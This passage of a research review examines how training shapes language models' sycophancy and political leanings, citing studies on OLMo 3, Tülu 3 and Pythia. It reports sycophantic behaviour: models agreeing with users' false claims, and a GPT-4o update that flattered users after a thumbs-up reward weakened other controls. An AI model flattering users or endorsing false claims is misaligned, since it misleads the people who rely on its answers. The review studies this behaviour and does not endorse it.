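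This evidence is indirect. The high-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a friendly tone. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so people's preferences could have shaped the examples before OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 learned from them. If so, sycophancy appears in these models during supervised fine-tuning but comes partly from the other models' preference training.

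### How a preference for agreement spreads

Preference training can still do harm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when it should make sycophancy worse. Agreement with false claims, like other traits in reinforcement learning, becomes more common when the answers that show it tend to score higher.

If every agreeing answer scores d points more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(kd), where k sets how strongly training favours high scores. When kd is 1, the same rater bias raises agreement with a false claim from 30% to 54% in one model, but from 1% to only 2.7% in another. Real scores vary, so even if corrections score higher on average, strong optimisation can favour agreement when a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores. This happens because the weight that training gives an answer grows exponentially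 with its score.

Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to raters who favour answers that match the user's view. Such differences were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration. Yang and colleagues found modest effects, which is compatible with this result because a particular preference dataset may reward agreement only slightly or not at all. In all three of their model families, though, the preferred responses activated the agreement direction more than the rejected ones.

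Stronger rewards can have a much larger effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of other rewards that limited sycophancy. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in trials liked it. OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

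Sycophancy has mixed results on the five tests. The clearest positive result is for reach, since Arora and colleagues found that training a model for any of 15 values made it more validating. These studies provide little evidence on withheld input or timing, because they compare finished checkpoints and don't change the base model's training data. Preference optimisation had opposite effects in different models, which suggests that later training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

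### Political leanings in the training text

Many studies have found that chatbots lean left. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work generally found a stronger leaning in instruction-tuned models than in their base models, which would point to post-training as a cause. But most of those models' training data wasn't public, so researchers couldn't check what it contained.

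In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of three open models. They took large samples, excluding collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
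| OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| Pythia pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference optimisation | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

Every collection contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance was greatest in post-training. The true imbalance may be larger, since the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in a validation set of news stories. Pretraining still contained far more political text in total. OLMo 3's pretraining data is over a thousand times the size of its fine-tuning data.

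Ceron and colleagues measured the models' opinions with 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from websites that help European voters choose a party. They varied the wording of each statement and the instructions, and collected 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the results into eight policy issues, including migration, the environment, and law and order, and compared each model's position with the balance of supporting and opposing documents in its training text.

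OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, but answered less consistently. Its positions correlated with its pretraining text at 0.92. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's positions correlated with the fine-tuning data at 0.96. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant.

### Whether the text explains the opinions

These correlations are high, but they rest on only eight issues and don't show which text a model learned its opinions from. The pretraining collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model trained on one would probably correlate almost as well with another it wasn't trained on. The post-training data leaned the same way, so the correlations also don't show how much each stage contributed.

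*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared an OLMo model's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with its post-training data and found no significant correlation. But only 15 of the cases had any relevant documents in the instruction data, and only 10 in the preference data, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The study does show that a model can have a position on a case that its post-training data hardly mentions. Such a position probably comes from pretraining or from generalisation from other subjects.

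Post-training can reverse the direction of a model's opinion. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo on seven political questions. Instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of them but reversed the leaning on several, including stay-at-home parenting, where both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama changed sides. The base models did not answer yes or no to direct questions, so the comparison depends partly on how researchers elicit their answers.

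The controlled experiments described earlier are better evidence of what post-training can do. Bhatia and colleagues' fine-tuning quickly set a model's stance on immigration, which, by the test of size, suggests that the model was already prepared to learn it. There is also some evidence of reach, since Ceron and colleagues cite work in which steering a model's politics in one language also changed its opinions in others.

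None of these studies removed political text from pretraining or moved it to a different stage, so the effects of withholding it or changing its timing remain untested. A political leaning seems easy to reverse with the right method, as Liu and colleagues showed with balanced fine-tuning. A base model's leaning may therefore survive in the finished assistant simply because ordinary post-training contains little political text, and most of that text leans the same way.
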